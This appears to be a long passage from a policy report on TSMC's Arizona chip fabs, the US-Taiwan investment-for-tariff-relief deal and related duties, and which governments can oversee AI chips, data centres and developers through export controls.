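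The second fab has a tighter schedule because TSMC brought it forward from 2028 at its American customers' urging, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). If Chen's installation date is right, TSMC has allowed less than a year for work that took two years in the first fab. The target is plausible because TSMC now has experienced staff in Phoenix and has made N3 chips in Taiwan since 2022, but it leaves little time to fix problems.

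Chen also reported that equipment would start arriving at the third fab in September 2027. Volume production would then begin in late 2029 at the first fab's pace, or could begin in the second half of 2028 at the pace planned for the second. Both dates fit TSMC's promise of production by the end of the decade.

### How much does the first fab make?

TSMC does not publish the first fab's monthly output, and the available capacity figures conflict. In 2020 TSMC planned for 20,000 wafers a month. In December 2022 it said the first two fabs together would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month, but did not divide the total between them. Outside estimates for the first fab alone go up to 30,000 a month. TSMC's current Arizona page gives only "tens of thousands" a month for the whole campus. The calculations below use 30,000 as a high case and 20,000 as the main case, because TSMC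 itself published the lower figure for the first fab.

Apple expects TSMC's Arizona fab to make more than 100 million chips in 2026 for products including iPhones, iPads and watches, GeekRadar reports. A wafer 30 centimetres across holds about 640 chips of 1 cm², of which perhaps 575 would work. At that size, Apple's chips would require about 14,500 wafers a month. If they averaged half that area, they would require about 6,600.

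Apple therefore probably uses between a third and three-quarters of the capacity of a 20,000-wafer line. Nvidia uses the same fab, and AMD has tested its fifth-generation EPYC server processors there. An N4 wafer in Phoenix can become phone chips or AI chips, so only part of the fab's capacity adds to the supply of accelerators.

According to the City of Phoenix, yields at the fab are comparable to those in Taiwan. The claim originated with TSMC, which has not released the defect rates needed to check it. Several demanding customers are buying from the fab, which gives the claim some support.

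### Profitable, but more expensive than Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona subsidiary made NT$36.1 billion (about US$1.1 billion) in profit in the first half of 2026, more than seven times as much as a year earlier, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026). It made NT$16.1 billion in all of 2025, according to Taiwanese press reports cited in Webull's *TSMC's Arizona Operations Poised for Bigger Profit This Year*. It is now TSMC's most profitable subsidiary outside Taiwan.

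Reports differ on how much this contributes to the group. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Overseas Plants in US and Japan Report H1 Profits* puts it at about 2.4 per cent of TSMC's net profit. Dividing the subsidiary's profit by the group profits reported in The Jordan Times' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC to invest another $100b in Arizona fabs* gives a higher number:

36.1 ÷ (572.5 + 706.6) = 2.8 per cent

The likely reason is an accounting adjustment. TSMC counted only NT$31.5 billion from Arizona in its own results, about 2.5 per cent of NT$1,279.1 billion. TSMC's *2026Q2 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) notes that a subsidiary's contribution excludes profit on sales within the group that outside customers have not yet paid for.

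Profit fell by 8 per cent between the first and second quarters. Analysts expect depreciation to put more pressure on profit as new fabs open. Depreciation spreads the cost of buildings and machines over their working lives, and a new fab incurs large charges before it has many chips to sell.

An Arizona fab could be profitable and still lower TSMC's average gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. That average was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter, so a fab with a 50 per cent margin would lower it, despite being very profitable by the standards of most industries. In October TSMC estimated that starting up its overseas fabs would take nearly 2 percentage points off its gross margin in 2026, and 3 to 4 points a year over the next several years as more American fabs begin production.

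On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, 2 points come to $3.5 billion. This is an upper limit for Arizona's share, because the estimate also covers fabs in other countries, including Japan. The estimate also leaves out any effect of higher American prices on demand. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab would cost her company between 5 and 20 per cent more than the same chips from Taiwan. The processor wafer is a small part of the price of an AI accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so buyers can easily absorb that difference, though makers of cheap devices would find it harder.

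### A Blackwell wafer's journey

In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States. Blackwell is the generation of accelerators that followed the H100. It uses a version of N4 that TSMC adapted for Nvidia, so the first fab could make it without waiting for newer equipment.

Each main Blackwell accelerator contains two very large processor dies of about 8 cm² each. Roughly 65 dies fit on a wafer, enough for 32 accelerators if none are defective. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, so one box leaving Phoenix can contain the processors for up to 800 accelerators. Air freight adds almost nothing to the cost of each accelerator.

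The wafers go to Taiwan, where TSMC cuts them into dies and discards those that failed their tests. In the version of CoWoS used for Blackwell, TSMC places two good dies beside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, on a layer that contains small silicon bridges. The bridges carry data between the dies fast enough for software to treat the pair as a single processor. TSMC then attaches the assembly to a base that connects it to a circuit board, and the finished package goes through further tests. A fault at this stage can waste both dies and all eight memory stacks.

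The accelerators then go to a server manufacturer. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that it was working with Foxconn on a plant in Houston and with Wistron on one in Fort Worth. A processor made in Phoenix and installed in a server in Texas would therefore cross the Pacific twice.

Packaging was already limiting supply before the Arizona expansion. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". While that remains true, making more wafers in Phoenix will not by itself produce more accelerators, because those wafers have to wait for the same packaging lines as wafers made in Taiwan.

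### When could the missing steps move?

TSMC told the Phoenix Business Journal in April that early construction had begun on its first packaging plant in Phoenix and on its fourth fab (*TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). In its December announcement, TSMC did not give an opening date or say which chips the plant would package.

Amkor, an American company that packages chips for other firms, may start packaging chips in Arizona before TSMC does. When it broke ground on a $7 billion project in Peoria, north-west of Phoenix, in October 2025, it planned to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. TSMC had agreed a year earlier to buy packaging, including CoWoS, and testing from Amkor in Arizona. Amkor will need time to qualify its production lines, so 2028 is the earliest year large numbers of accelerators could be made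 in Arizona from blank wafer to finished package.

Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico and offers an alternative to CoWoS called EMIB-T. Wei welcomed the extra capacity when an analyst asked about it. But a customer cannot simply send Blackwell dies there, because designers lay out a chip's connections for one packaging method. EMIB-T could matter more for accelerators that are still being designed.

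Memory would remain a gap even after Amkor opens. These are the main American plans, with the dates that the companies gave when they announced or last revised them in 2024 and 2025:

| Company and site | What it would do | Planned start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho | Make memory dies | 2027 |
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | Stack and package high-bandwidth memory | Second half of 2028 |
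| Micron, site not announced | Stack and package high-bandwidth memory | No date |

SK Hynix plans to make memory dies in South Korea and ship them to its Indiana plant for stacking. This reverses the Blackwell arrangement by keeping wafer fabrication in Asia and moving packaging to the United States. Of the three suppliers, only Micron plans to both make and stack dies in the United States. An accelerator built in the United States would therefore need either memory from Micron, which has about a fifth of the market, or dies from Korea.

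If every project keeps to its schedule, an accelerator could have its processor made in Phoenix, its memory stacked in Indiana and its packaging done in Peoria by about the end of 2028. But the blank wafers, chemicals, packaging materials and EUV machines would still come largely from abroad.

### Arizona's share of TSMC's advanced output

TSMC's advanced processes, which it defines as 7-nanometre and newer, brought in 79 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when its total revenue was $46.7 billion. We can estimate the number of advanced wafers by assuming an average price of $18,000, roughly what analysts think customers pay for an N4 wafer. Wafers made on newer processes cost more, and those made on older ones cost less.

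$46.7 billion × 0.79 = $36.9 billion a quarter

$36.9 billion ÷ $18,000 = 2.05 million wafers a quarter, or about 683,000 a month

20,000 ÷ 683,000 = 2.9 per cent

At 30,000 wafers a month, Arizona's share would be 4.4 per cent. The method slightly overstates TSMC's total because some of the company's revenue comes from packaging and other services, so Arizona's share could be a little higher in both cases. A range of 3 to 5 per cent is reasonable.

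The subsidiary's profit suggests the lower figure is too low. At 20,000 wafers a month and $18,000 each, Arizona would have earned about $2.2 billion in revenue in six months, and its $1.1 billion profit would be half of that. TSMC as a whole keeps only slightly more than half its revenue as net profit, and Arizona's costs are higher. So the fab is probably making more than 20,000 wafers a month or charging more for them, though subsidies and prices set within the group may also have raised its profit.

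For 2030, suppose the first fab makes 20,000 wafers a month and the second makes 30,000, which together match TSMC's 2022 figure. Suppose also that the third fab is as large as the second and fully running, and that TSMC's total advanced output has grown by half:

(20,000 + 30,000 + 30,000) ÷ (683,000 × 1.5) = 7.8 per cent

If TSMC's total output doubled instead, the share would be 5.9 per cent. If it grew by half and a fourth fab of 30,000 wafers were also fully running, the share would be 10.7 per cent. Growth elsewhere matters a great deal because TSMC plans 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six in all other countries. It expects its N2 capacity alone to more than double in 2027.

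These estimates are far below the 30 per cent that officials often quote. That figure covers only TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips, leaving out N3 and all older processes. Arizona has none of this capacity now, but the City of Phoenix says the state will have about 30 per cent of it once the announced fabs are complete. The forecast has no date, and the Phoenix Business Journal reported in April that construction under the earlier $165 billion plan already extended beyond 2030.

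TSMC has used the 30 per cent figure since 2025, when it planned four Arizona fabs for these processes, the third to the sixth. In a finished network with 100 units of capacity, Arizona would have 30, or 7.5 per fab if the four were the same size. If only the third fab were running in 2030 and the 70 units elsewhere were complete, Arizona's share would be 7.5 ÷ 77.5, or about 10 per cent. With two fabs running, it would be 15 ÷ 85, or about 18 per cent. The share would be higher if Taiwan's new fabs were late too.

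### How far behind Taiwan?

TSMC's newest working process in Arizona is N4, while in Taiwan it has made N2 chips in volume since the last quarter of 2025. The delay between a process entering volume production in Taiwan and in Arizona is longer for N3 than it was for N4.

| Process | Taiwan | Arizona | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N4 | 2022 | Late 2024 | About 2 to 3 years |
| N3 | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 | Nearly 5 years |
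| N2 | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade | About 3 to 5 years |
| A14 | 2028 | No date | Unknown |

TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and starts production near its research teams, who can correct problems as they appear. Wei said in July that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and reaching volume production takes five to seven years. The $265 billion plan includes a research centre in Phoenix, but TSMC has not said it will launch a new process there.

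The gap is smaller for AI accelerators than for chips in general, because phone makers usually adopt a new process first. Nvidia made Blackwell on a version of N4 when Apple was already selling phones with N3 chips. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, is Nvidia's current generation. It uses N3 and began reaching customers in 2026. Phoenix can make Blackwell now, but it can't make Rubin until its second fab opens. If that fab opens on time, Phoenix could start making processors of Rubin's generation about a year after Taiwan.

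AMD intends to use later processes in Phoenix, making sixth-generation EPYC server processors on N2 and some future products on A14, but it has not said when production there will start. It already sells sixth-generation EPYC chips made elsewhere, so by the time Phoenix can produce them, Taiwan will probably be making their successors.

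## How do the investment-for-tariff-relief deals work, and have they moved production?

Besides subsidies, the United States offers lower import duties to countries and companies that invest there. The most important deal for AI is with Taiwan, and it ties the number of chips a Taiwanese company may import duty-free to the capacity that company builds in the United States. This offer is worth little until the United States imposes a broad duty on chips. In January 2026 the government put a 25 per cent duty on a narrow group of AI chips and exempted those going to American data centres. By early December it had not imposed a broader duty.

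### What each side promised

The United States and Taiwan signed their deal on 15 January 2026 through unofficial representative offices, because they have no formal diplomatic relations. *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet, sets out the terms. Taiwanese chip and technology companies are to make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in the United States, in chips, energy and AI. Taiwan is also to provide at least $250 billion of credit guarantees for further investment by its companies.

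A credit guarantee costs Taiwan money only when a borrower defaults and Taiwan has to repay the lender. If 2 per cent of $250 billion in guaranteed loans failed and lenders recovered nothing, the cost would be $5 billion. Adding the two $250 billion sums to get $500 billion therefore overstates what anyone has promised to spend.

The guarantees could help the smaller companies that supply fabs with chemicals and parts, which can't borrow as cheaply as TSMC. But cheaper loans don't solve these companies' other problem, a shortage of local customers.

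In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent, down from 20 per cent. The general tariffs of 2025 exempted chips and most computers, so the cap mattered most to Taiwan's other exporters. An American expert told Taiwan's Central News Agency in June that chips and related parts make up about 70 per cent of US imports from Taiwan.

According to the fact sheet, a Taiwanese company building new US chip capacity could import a set quantity of chips without paying "future" Section 232 duties, and would pay a reduced rate on anything above that quantity. Section 232 is part of a 1962 trade law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds.

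The two governments did not release the full text in January, as the law firm Thompson Hine noted at the time. The fact sheet gives no deadline for the $250 billion, no penalty for missing it and no rule for which investments count as new. TSMC had already announced $165 billion for Arizona before the deal and added $100 billion in July 2026. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported another $100 billion in December, for a total of $365 billion, but TSMC then explained that this was the July money. TSMC has pledged 40 per cent of Taiwan's commitment if only the July money counts. If the earlier $165 billion also counts, TSMC's $265 billion exceeds the whole commitment, and no other Taiwanese company needs to invest anything.

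### How the duty-free quota works

During an approved construction period, a company may import 2.5 times the capacity it plans to build. Once the project is complete, it may import 1.5 times its new US capacity. For a fab planned at 20,000 wafers a month, the monthly figures are:

| | During construction | After completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty-free imports | 2.5 × 20,000 = 50,000 | 1.5 × 20,000 = 30,000 |
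| Wafers made in the United States | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total duty-free supply | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The total stays at 50,000 if the fab runs at full capacity and the company sells all its output in the United States. American production is then 40 per cent of the company's US sales (20,000 ÷ 50,000). A company can therefore keep making 60 per cent of the chips it sells in the United States in Taiwan without paying the duty.

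The quota gives a company that sells more than this a strong reason to expand. Suppose it sells 60,000 wafers a month in the United States, so that 10,000 are taxed. If it adds capacity for one more wafer a month, that wafer replaces an import and the quota rises by 1.5, so 2.5 fewer wafers are taxed. With a 25 per cent duty and the $18,000 wafer price used earlier, the company would save:

2.5 × $18,000 × 0.25 × 12 months = $135,000 a year

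In 2022 TSMC planned to spend $40 billion on two fabs that would together make 50,000 wafers a month, which works out at $800,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. The tariff saving would pay back about 17 per cent of that cost each year. That share would be lower if the reduced rate above the quota were well below 25 per cent, and much higher if the duty applied to finished accelerators, whose price includes memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit.

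The same formula gives a company less reason to finish a fab. During construction, the company can supply all 50,000 wafers from Taiwan, where they cost less to make. Once the fab opens, the company must make 20,000 of them in the United States to keep the same duty-free total. A company that looked only at cost would prefer to build slowly. Officials could prevent this by setting a short construction period and ending the quota if the company overran it, but the fact sheet does not specify how long the period lasts or what happens afterwards.

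Packaging creates another difficulty because Blackwell wafers made in Phoenix go to Taiwan to be packaged and come back as finished accelerators. If customs officers treated these as imports, all 50,000 wafers in the example would count against the 30,000 quota, and 20,000 would be taxed. The company would then pay duty on chips it had made in Arizona. Exempting returning American wafers or packaging them in the United States would solve the problem.

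The size of the quota also depends on whether officials measure capacity in wafers, chips or dollars. If they count wafers, a fab that makes cheap chips on an old process earns the same quota per wafer as one that makes AI processors. It is unclear who could use the quota, because TSMC would earn it but Nvidia's server manufacturers often import the accelerators.

TSMC's quota could be very large. Under the assumptions used earlier for 2030, the first three Arizona fabs would have a combined capacity of about 80,000 wafers a month, which would let TSMC import 200,000 a month duty-free. That is about 29 per cent of its present output of advanced wafers. Many of TSMC's chips reach the United States inside phones and servers assembled elsewhere, so it might never use up its quota if the duty covered only chips.

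### The duty that exists today

President Trump imposed the current 25 per cent duty on 14 January 2026, the day before the Taiwan deal. The duty is narrow in scope, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). It applies within three tariff categories for computers and their parts, and only to logic chips whose performance and memory bandwidth fall within certain ranges. Those ranges cover AI accelerators but not ordinary laptops.

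Even chips within those ranges are exempt if the buyer intends them for data centres, repairs, research, startups, the public sector, consumer electronics or civil industrial uses. The data-centre exception matters most because nearly all AI accelerators end up in data centres. It covers only sites above 100 megawatts. The sites that train frontier models are well above that size, so the largest AI companies avoid the duty more easily than a firm with a small server hall.

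Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 without paying much of the duty. A 25 per cent duty on all of those machines would have raised $35.8 billion, which is an upper limit on the exemption's value because the duty would not have covered some of the machines anyway.

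Chips that pass through the United States on their way to China do not qualify for the data-centre exception. In December 2025 the president allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 accelerators to Chinese companies. According to a November letter from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, these chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, incur the 25 per cent duty on entry, and then leave for China under an export licence (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

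Wyden and Neal argue that the duty amounts to a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. They are political opponents of the president and were announcing an investigation, so their account of his motives warrants caution. On $1 billion of H200s bound for China, the government would collect $250 million, while the same chips would enter free if they were bound for a large data centre in Texas. At present the duty does more to raise money from sales to China than to reward chipmaking in Arizona.

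### Why taxing chips could push data centres abroad

The exemption exists because the government wants both chip factories and data centres in the United States, and a duty on chips helps the factories but makes the data centres more expensive. Without the exemption, a company importing $10 billion of taxed hardware would pay up to $2.5 billion more to install it in the United States than in a country without such a duty. The difference would be smaller if the seller cut its price, but Nvidia has little reason to do that while customers are waiting for its chips.

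A data centre abroad can serve American users over the internet, and the United States charges no duty on the model's output. A tariff therefore protects a chip factory much better than it protects a data centre. The cost of the tariff would also recur, because owners replace accelerators every few years.

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a 25 per cent duty on chips and servers would work like a 15.6 per cent tax on building a data centre, adding about $1.6 billion to the cost of a $10 billion project. This implies that the taxed equipment makes up about 62 per cent of the cost (15.6 ÷ 25), with the rest going on things like land, buildings and power. CCIA is a trade association for computer and internet companies, some of which would have to pay the duty.

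CCIA also claims that the duty would put $900 billion of investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, or $180 billion a year. Its June estimate was $90 billion a year, and part of the increase came from a larger spending forecast. These totals are much less reliable than the 15.6 per cent because they depend on how strongly companies react to higher costs, and a project "at risk" might still go ahead late or at a smaller size. Many owners would also stay for reasons unrelated to hardware prices, such as a power connection they had waited years to get.

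A quota large enough to cover Nvidia's accelerators would reduce the conflict, because they could enter duty-free even if the data-centre exemption ended. It would not help with complete servers from Mexico if the government also taxed those without giving them a quota. CCIA reports that the United States imported 24 per cent fewer processing units from Mexico in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same period a year before, while their total value more than doubled. The average price per unit therefore rose to more than 2.6 times its earlier level (2 ÷ 0.76), which makes the exemption more valuable.

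If the tariffs covered imported chips but not imported servers, a manufacturer could avoid the duty by installing the chips in servers in Mexico instead of Texas. Taxing both would remove that advantage but make American data centres more expensive. Stan reports that the January proclamation also allows for duties on chipmaking equipment. These would raise the cost of the American fabs that the tariffs are supposed to encourage, since much of their machinery comes from the Netherlands and Japan.

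### The terms for South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan made their deals in 2025. Each promised to invest more than Taiwan's $250 billion, but the money is not only for chips.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment promised | $250 billion, plus $250 billion of guarantees | $350 billion | $550 billion |
| Ceiling on the general tariff | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Treatment of chips | Duty-free quota tied to US capacity | No worse than comparable competitors | No worse than other countries, according to Japanese officials |

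South Korea's clause promises its chipmakers tariff rates "no less favourable" than those of any competitor with an equal or larger chip trade, according to The News International's *US chip tariffs risk South Korea standoff* (2026). Taiwan is the obvious comparison, but the same rules could produce very different results for the two countries because Taiwan's quota depends on new chip production capacity in the United States.

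Samsung is building a fab in Texas and could earn a quota with it. SK Hynix, the largest supplier of high-bandwidth memory, is building a packaging plant in Indiana that will make no wafers. If officials count only wafers, SK Hynix's quota of 2.5 times capacity would be zero. South Korea could argue that packaging capacity should count too, and the published terms don't settle this.

A chip duty would also be hard to apply directly to this memory. The present duty covers only logic chips. SK Hynix sends much of its high-bandwidth memory to Taiwan, where TSMC puts it into accelerators, so it enters the United States as part of another company's product. The threat of a tariff therefore falls more heavily on Nvidia and its server manufacturers than on SK Hynix, the company that would have to move production.

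Japan's chip terms matter less for accelerators because Japan makes few of the leading processors. It mainly supplies equipment and materials, such as blank wafers, so a duty on chipmaking equipment would affect it more than a duty on chips.

### The legal basis has changed since the deals

The general tariffs that led Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to negotiate no longer exist in their original form. President Trump imposed them in 2025 under emergency powers. The Supreme Court ruled them unlawful in February 2026, a month after the Taiwan deal, and the government turned to trade laws as the legal basis for tariffs instead, as the Taiwanese broadcaster PTS explains.

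| Law | What the government has used it for | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency powers | The general tariffs of 2025 | Struck down in February |
| Section 122 of the Trade Act | A temporary 10% tariff on most countries | Limited by law to 150 days |
| Section 301 of the Trade Act | Duties over forced labour | In force |
| Section 301 of the Trade Act | Duties over excess manufacturing capacity | Proposed, with hearings from 25 January |
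| Section 232 | The 25% duty on some AI chips | In force |

Section 301 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) impose duties on a country whose policies are unreasonable and burden American trade, after investigating and inviting comments. In July it imposed duties on countries that it judged were doing too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. Taiwan's rate was 10 per cent, and its vice-premier said the United States had recognised the commitments Taiwan made in their agreement, according to 三立新聞網's *美國新關稅出爐！台灣獲10%且不疊加 行政院：持續爭取最佳利益*. South Korea's rate was 12.5 per cent.

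On 25 November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing, which could justify further duties. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would each face a ceiling of 15 per cent. For South Korea, this would add up to 2.5 percentage points to the 12.5 per cent already in force (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, puts South Korea's figure at up to 25 per cent, subject to existing trade commitments, which would bring it back to 15.

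The November proposals do not impose a general chip tariff. The proposal for Japan excludes goods already under Section 232 duties, including semiconductors, according to 日本時事新聞's *米USTR、日本製品に最大15％の関税案 通商法301条で「過剰生産」と判定* (2026). It is unclear whether this exclusion covers memory, because the January duty does not. In its findings on South Korea, USTR mentions that two companies hold more than 70 per cent of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. CCIA objects that the inputs for AI computing are in short supply, so a duty meant to address a surplus would only raise their prices.

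The new legal basis is probably stronger than the old one. Courts have upheld large Section 301 tariffs on China. The February ruling concerned emergency powers, so it left the Section 232 chip duty in place. But federal courts have cut back the tariff programme twice this year (Almazora, 2026, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*), and companies may challenge the new duties too.

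Taiwan's legislature, the Legislative Yuan, has to review the deal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The United States and Taiwan have signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, but the legislature had not approved it as of June, and there is no sign that it has voted since. Scholars quoted in *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅 學者示警：301稅率無上限* (廖, 2026) warned that the United States could raise tariffs if the legislature rejected the agreement, because Section 301 sets no maximum rate.

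The United States has begun to give Taiwan some of the promised relief despite the missing vote. In late May it announced that it would cut its Section 232 duties on Taiwanese car parts and some metal products, backdated to 1 May, PTS reports. The chip quota has no effect yet because there is no broad chip duty for it to exempt anyone from.

### What has the government decided about wider chip tariffs?

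It had made no final decision by 6 December. The Commerce Department was supposed to report by 1 July on the market for chips used in data centres, so that the president could decide whether to change the duty. It had not published the report by late August, and on 23 October CCIA described the exemption as still under review.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed in September that he wanted to link tariff relief to investment, telling CNBC, "If you build here, you don't pay" (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). Politico had reported a week earlier that officials were considering duties on products that contain chips, including laptops, games consoles and data-centre servers. Another idea was to give each country its own rate and quota, with guidance for its main chipmakers. Country quotas could replace or complicate the formula that Taiwan negotiated in January.

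On 4 December, after the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, President Trump said that companies without US factories could face tariffs of up to 300 per cent, depending on the industry, but he did not announce a new chip duty. The threatened rates are far above the actual ones, since large American data centres still pay no tariff on imported accelerators.

### Have the deals moved production?

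No fab planned because of the January deal with Taiwan can be making chips yet. The deal is less than a year old, and TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years to go from announcement to volume production. All the leading-edge wafers now made in Arizona come from projects that began years before the deal. So far, the investment-for-tariff-relief deals could have changed only what companies plan to build and how quickly they build it.

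The agreement can account for at most $100 billion of the $265 billion TSMC has pledged, or 38 per cent. TSMC pledged that $100 billion in July 2026, six months after the agreement, and said in December that it had not increased the total since. It had announced $65 billion before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so that money cannot be a response to his tariffs. It added the other $100 billion in March 2025, when he was threatening to tax imported chips but had not yet done so. Tariff pressure in general, including the threats of 2025, can therefore account for at most $200 billion.

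The real effect is probably smaller than either limit, because demand for AI chips was rising at the same time. TSMC gave customer demand as its reason for the July increase, while the Commerce Department credited the agreement. Both have an interest in their own explanation, since TSMC does not want its shareholders to think it is building factories under political pressure, and the department wants to show that its deal worked.

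The agreement may have influenced the choice of location, which demand alone does not explain, but subsidies and customers who want a supplier outside Taiwan may have influenced it too. Separating these causes properly would require an estimate of what TSMC would have announced in July without the agreement, and no study has made one.

A broader duty could make American-made chips cheaper than Taiwanese ones. If a chip from Taiwan costs $100, the Arizona version would cost between $105 and $120, based on the premium that AMD's chief executive quoted. A 25 per cent duty would raise the price of the Taiwanese chip to $125. But the Taiwanese chip still costs $100 under the data-centre exemption, and it would cost the same within TSMC's quota. The present duty therefore gives the main buyers of AI chips no reason to switch.

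This comparison works best for a chip that a company can make and finish in the United States. A processor made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan could be taxed when it returned, and would then cost more than one made entirely in Taiwan. Until packaging plants open in Arizona, a high duty could raise the price of accelerators without moving packaging, the step that limits their supply.

Higher duties would not do much to speed up construction either, because they can make a company more willing to build but don't supply the workers it needs. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) reports that TSMC's finance chief said in July that the company faced "physical constraints" in Arizona, including too few construction workers and limited infrastructure. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that opposes the tariffs, but the remark comes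 from TSMC and fits the delays at other American fabs. The article also cites an industry forecast that the United States will be short 127,000 to 157,000 chip and electronics workers by 2030.

SK Hynix's record is also evidence against a strong effect so far. In August 2026 it broke ground on a $4 billion packaging plant in Indiana that it had announced in 2024. Lee reports that it now aims to begin mass production there in the second half of 2029, a year later than its earlier target. No accelerator will have both its memory stacking and its final packaging done in the United States before then, unless Micron opens a stacking plant there sooner.

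SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm has meanwhile dropped a project about 11 times the size of the one in Indiana. It had planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York, to make NAND flash, which is used for storage, rather than the fast memory that accelerators need. SK Hynix wanted to help pay for the plants with revenue from an expanded NAND factory in Dalian, China, but the US government did not grant export licences for the American-made equipment that the expansion required. In this case, the United States lost more planned investment because of its export controls on China than it has visibly gained from SK Hynix through the tariff threat.

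Companies also have to judge how long the tariffs will last. President Trump's term ends in January 2029. At the pace of TSMC's first fab, a fab announced today would start production in 2031, and by then another president could have changed or ended the duty. The quota makes this uncertainty less of a deterrent because companies get most of its benefit during construction, but only if the government first imposes a duty worth avoiding.

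## Which governments can oversee what, and does a fab's location matter?

The subsidies and tariff deals affect only where companies make the chips, which is one of the four locations described earlier. Each location gives governments different powers. They can inspect buildings on their territory, give orders to companies incorporated there, stop goods at the border and set conditions for selling to their residents. The United States also claims authority over most AI chips that foreign companies make abroad, so it had a good deal of control over TSMC's output before the Arizona fab opened.

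### What each location lets a government do

A government with a fab on its territory can inspect the plant, demand production records, license exports and, if its laws allow, order the plant to close. The records show how many wafers each customer bought but can't show how the chips will be used, because the same Nvidia processor can train a frontier model or simulate the weather, and it leaves the fab months before a data centre switches it on.

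Data centres are much closer than fabs to the activity that worries regulators. Inspectors can count the machines, ask who rents them and compare the answers with the electricity bill. Cutting the power stops a training run at once, whereas closing a fab affects only future supply. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the largest sites regularly report their usage. He cites a method for checking these reports in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip fails to answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

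Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so most of this power over data centres is already American.

A developer's home government can question the developer's staff, subpoena its test results and forbid it to release a model, even if the developer rents its machines in another country. But the government can do these things only if the law allows it to. When Belfield wrote, a US executive order required developers to tell the government about the largest training runs and share safety results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended that requirement even though the developers were still American.

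The government of the country where people use an AI product can fine the seller or bar the product. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI changed its privacy practices. It needed no authority over OpenAI's chips to do this. This power works poorly on open-weight models, because a ban does not delete copies people have already downloaded.

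### How a US rule covers a chip made in Taiwan

Export controls require a government licence before specified goods or technology go abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, dates the rule to 1959 and argues that the rule's recent growth increasingly conflicts with international and US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, publishes the text as *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. For AI chips, a seller has to answer four questions.

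1. How did the factory make the chip? The rule covers the direct product of listed American technology or software. It also covers anything from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Testing machines count, and so do machines that a foreign company built using American technology.
2. What kind of chip is it? The list includes AI accelerators above certain performance levels and the computers that contain them.
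3. Where is it going? The 2024 text named groups of countries. The current version applies worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
4. Does this particular sale need a licence? The first three answers only bring the chip under American export law. The need for a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

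A Blackwell processor made at a TSMC fab in Taiwan, for example, meets the first condition because the fab uses machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials, and it meets the second because of its performance. A server manufacturer therefore needs a US licence to sell the finished accelerator to a company in Shanghai, even if the accelerator has never been in the United States. A sale to a German company generally doesn't need a licence unless the buyer's parent company is Chinese.

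American officials cannot search a fab in Tainan to enforce US export controls. They rely on threats to fine a company or cut it off from the American machines, software and spare parts that every leading-edge fab needs. Most accelerators are simpler to control, because Nvidia and AMD are American companies and the government can forbid them to sell to a particular customer, whoever makes the chips.

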